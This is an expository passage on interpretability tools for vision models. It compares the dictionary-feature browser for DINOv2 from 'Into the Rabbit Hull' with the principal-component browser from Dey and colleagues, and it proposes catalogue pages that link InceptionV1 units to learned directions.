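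### Catalogues of learned features

*Into the Rabbit Hull* comes with an online browser for the vision transformer DINOv2. The researchers believe the browser is the largest interactive display of this kind for any general-purpose vision model. Its dictionary has 32,000 entries, about eight of which describe each 768-number activation vector. The researchers arranged the entries on a UMAP map and coloured each one by its importance for three tasks: naming the object in a photograph, marking out regions and estimating depth. Importance is an entry's average value multiplied by how strongly its direction counts towards the task's output.

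The tasks rely on different entries. Marking out regions depends on boundary detectors, and estimating depth depends on three families of visual cues. Classification uses what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere in a photograph except on the object. If such an entry is active all around a rabbit, a page that crops each photograph to its most active region will show grass, and a reader will call the entry a grass detector. To describe it correctly, the reader needs whole photographs with the activity marked on them.

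The same researchers doubt that a list of directions is the final answer. They found that entries important for the same task point in more similar directions than expected by chance, and that some pairs point in opposite directions, like the two ends of one scale. They hypothesise that an activation vector combines positions within several regions, such as rabbit among animals and brown among colours. This hypothesis is similar to the argument for blocks.

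Dey and his co-authors also published a browser. It shows units and principal components for every layer of AlexNet, and principal components for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ten layers of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Readers can browse 64 components per layer, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The pictures for each component run from one end to the other, so they include middling responses, which Microscope's top photographs left out.

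Both browsers meet Microscope's aim of making it quick and easy to look inside a model. The DINOv2 browser spares users from training on 1.4 million photographs, each with 261 activation vectors, for 50 rounds. The browsers work less well as shared references. The DINOv2 browser covers only one model, so it can't be used to compare several. The browser from Dey and colleagues covers four, but 64 components leave out most of the directions in the larger layers. An entry number is also meaningless without the exact dictionary it came from. If that dictionary disappeared, the entry would be harder to recover than unit 4c:447, which anyone can still find in the public weights of InceptionV1.

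A catalogue could have pages for both units and learned directions. Every learned direction is a list of weights on units, so a program can link each unit to the directions that give it the most weight, and each direction back to its units. The page for 3b:359 would keep its permanent number and list two single curves and one doubtful double curve, each with its own photographs. Bozoukov, citing Microscope, says that an important next step for InceptionV1 is to build dashboards for viewing all the learned features at once. *Structuring Sparsity* includes a sample of what a page for a block might look like, with a cloud of points running from cabbages to cauliflowers, synthetic pictures along the way, and photographs coloured to show where each patch belongs.
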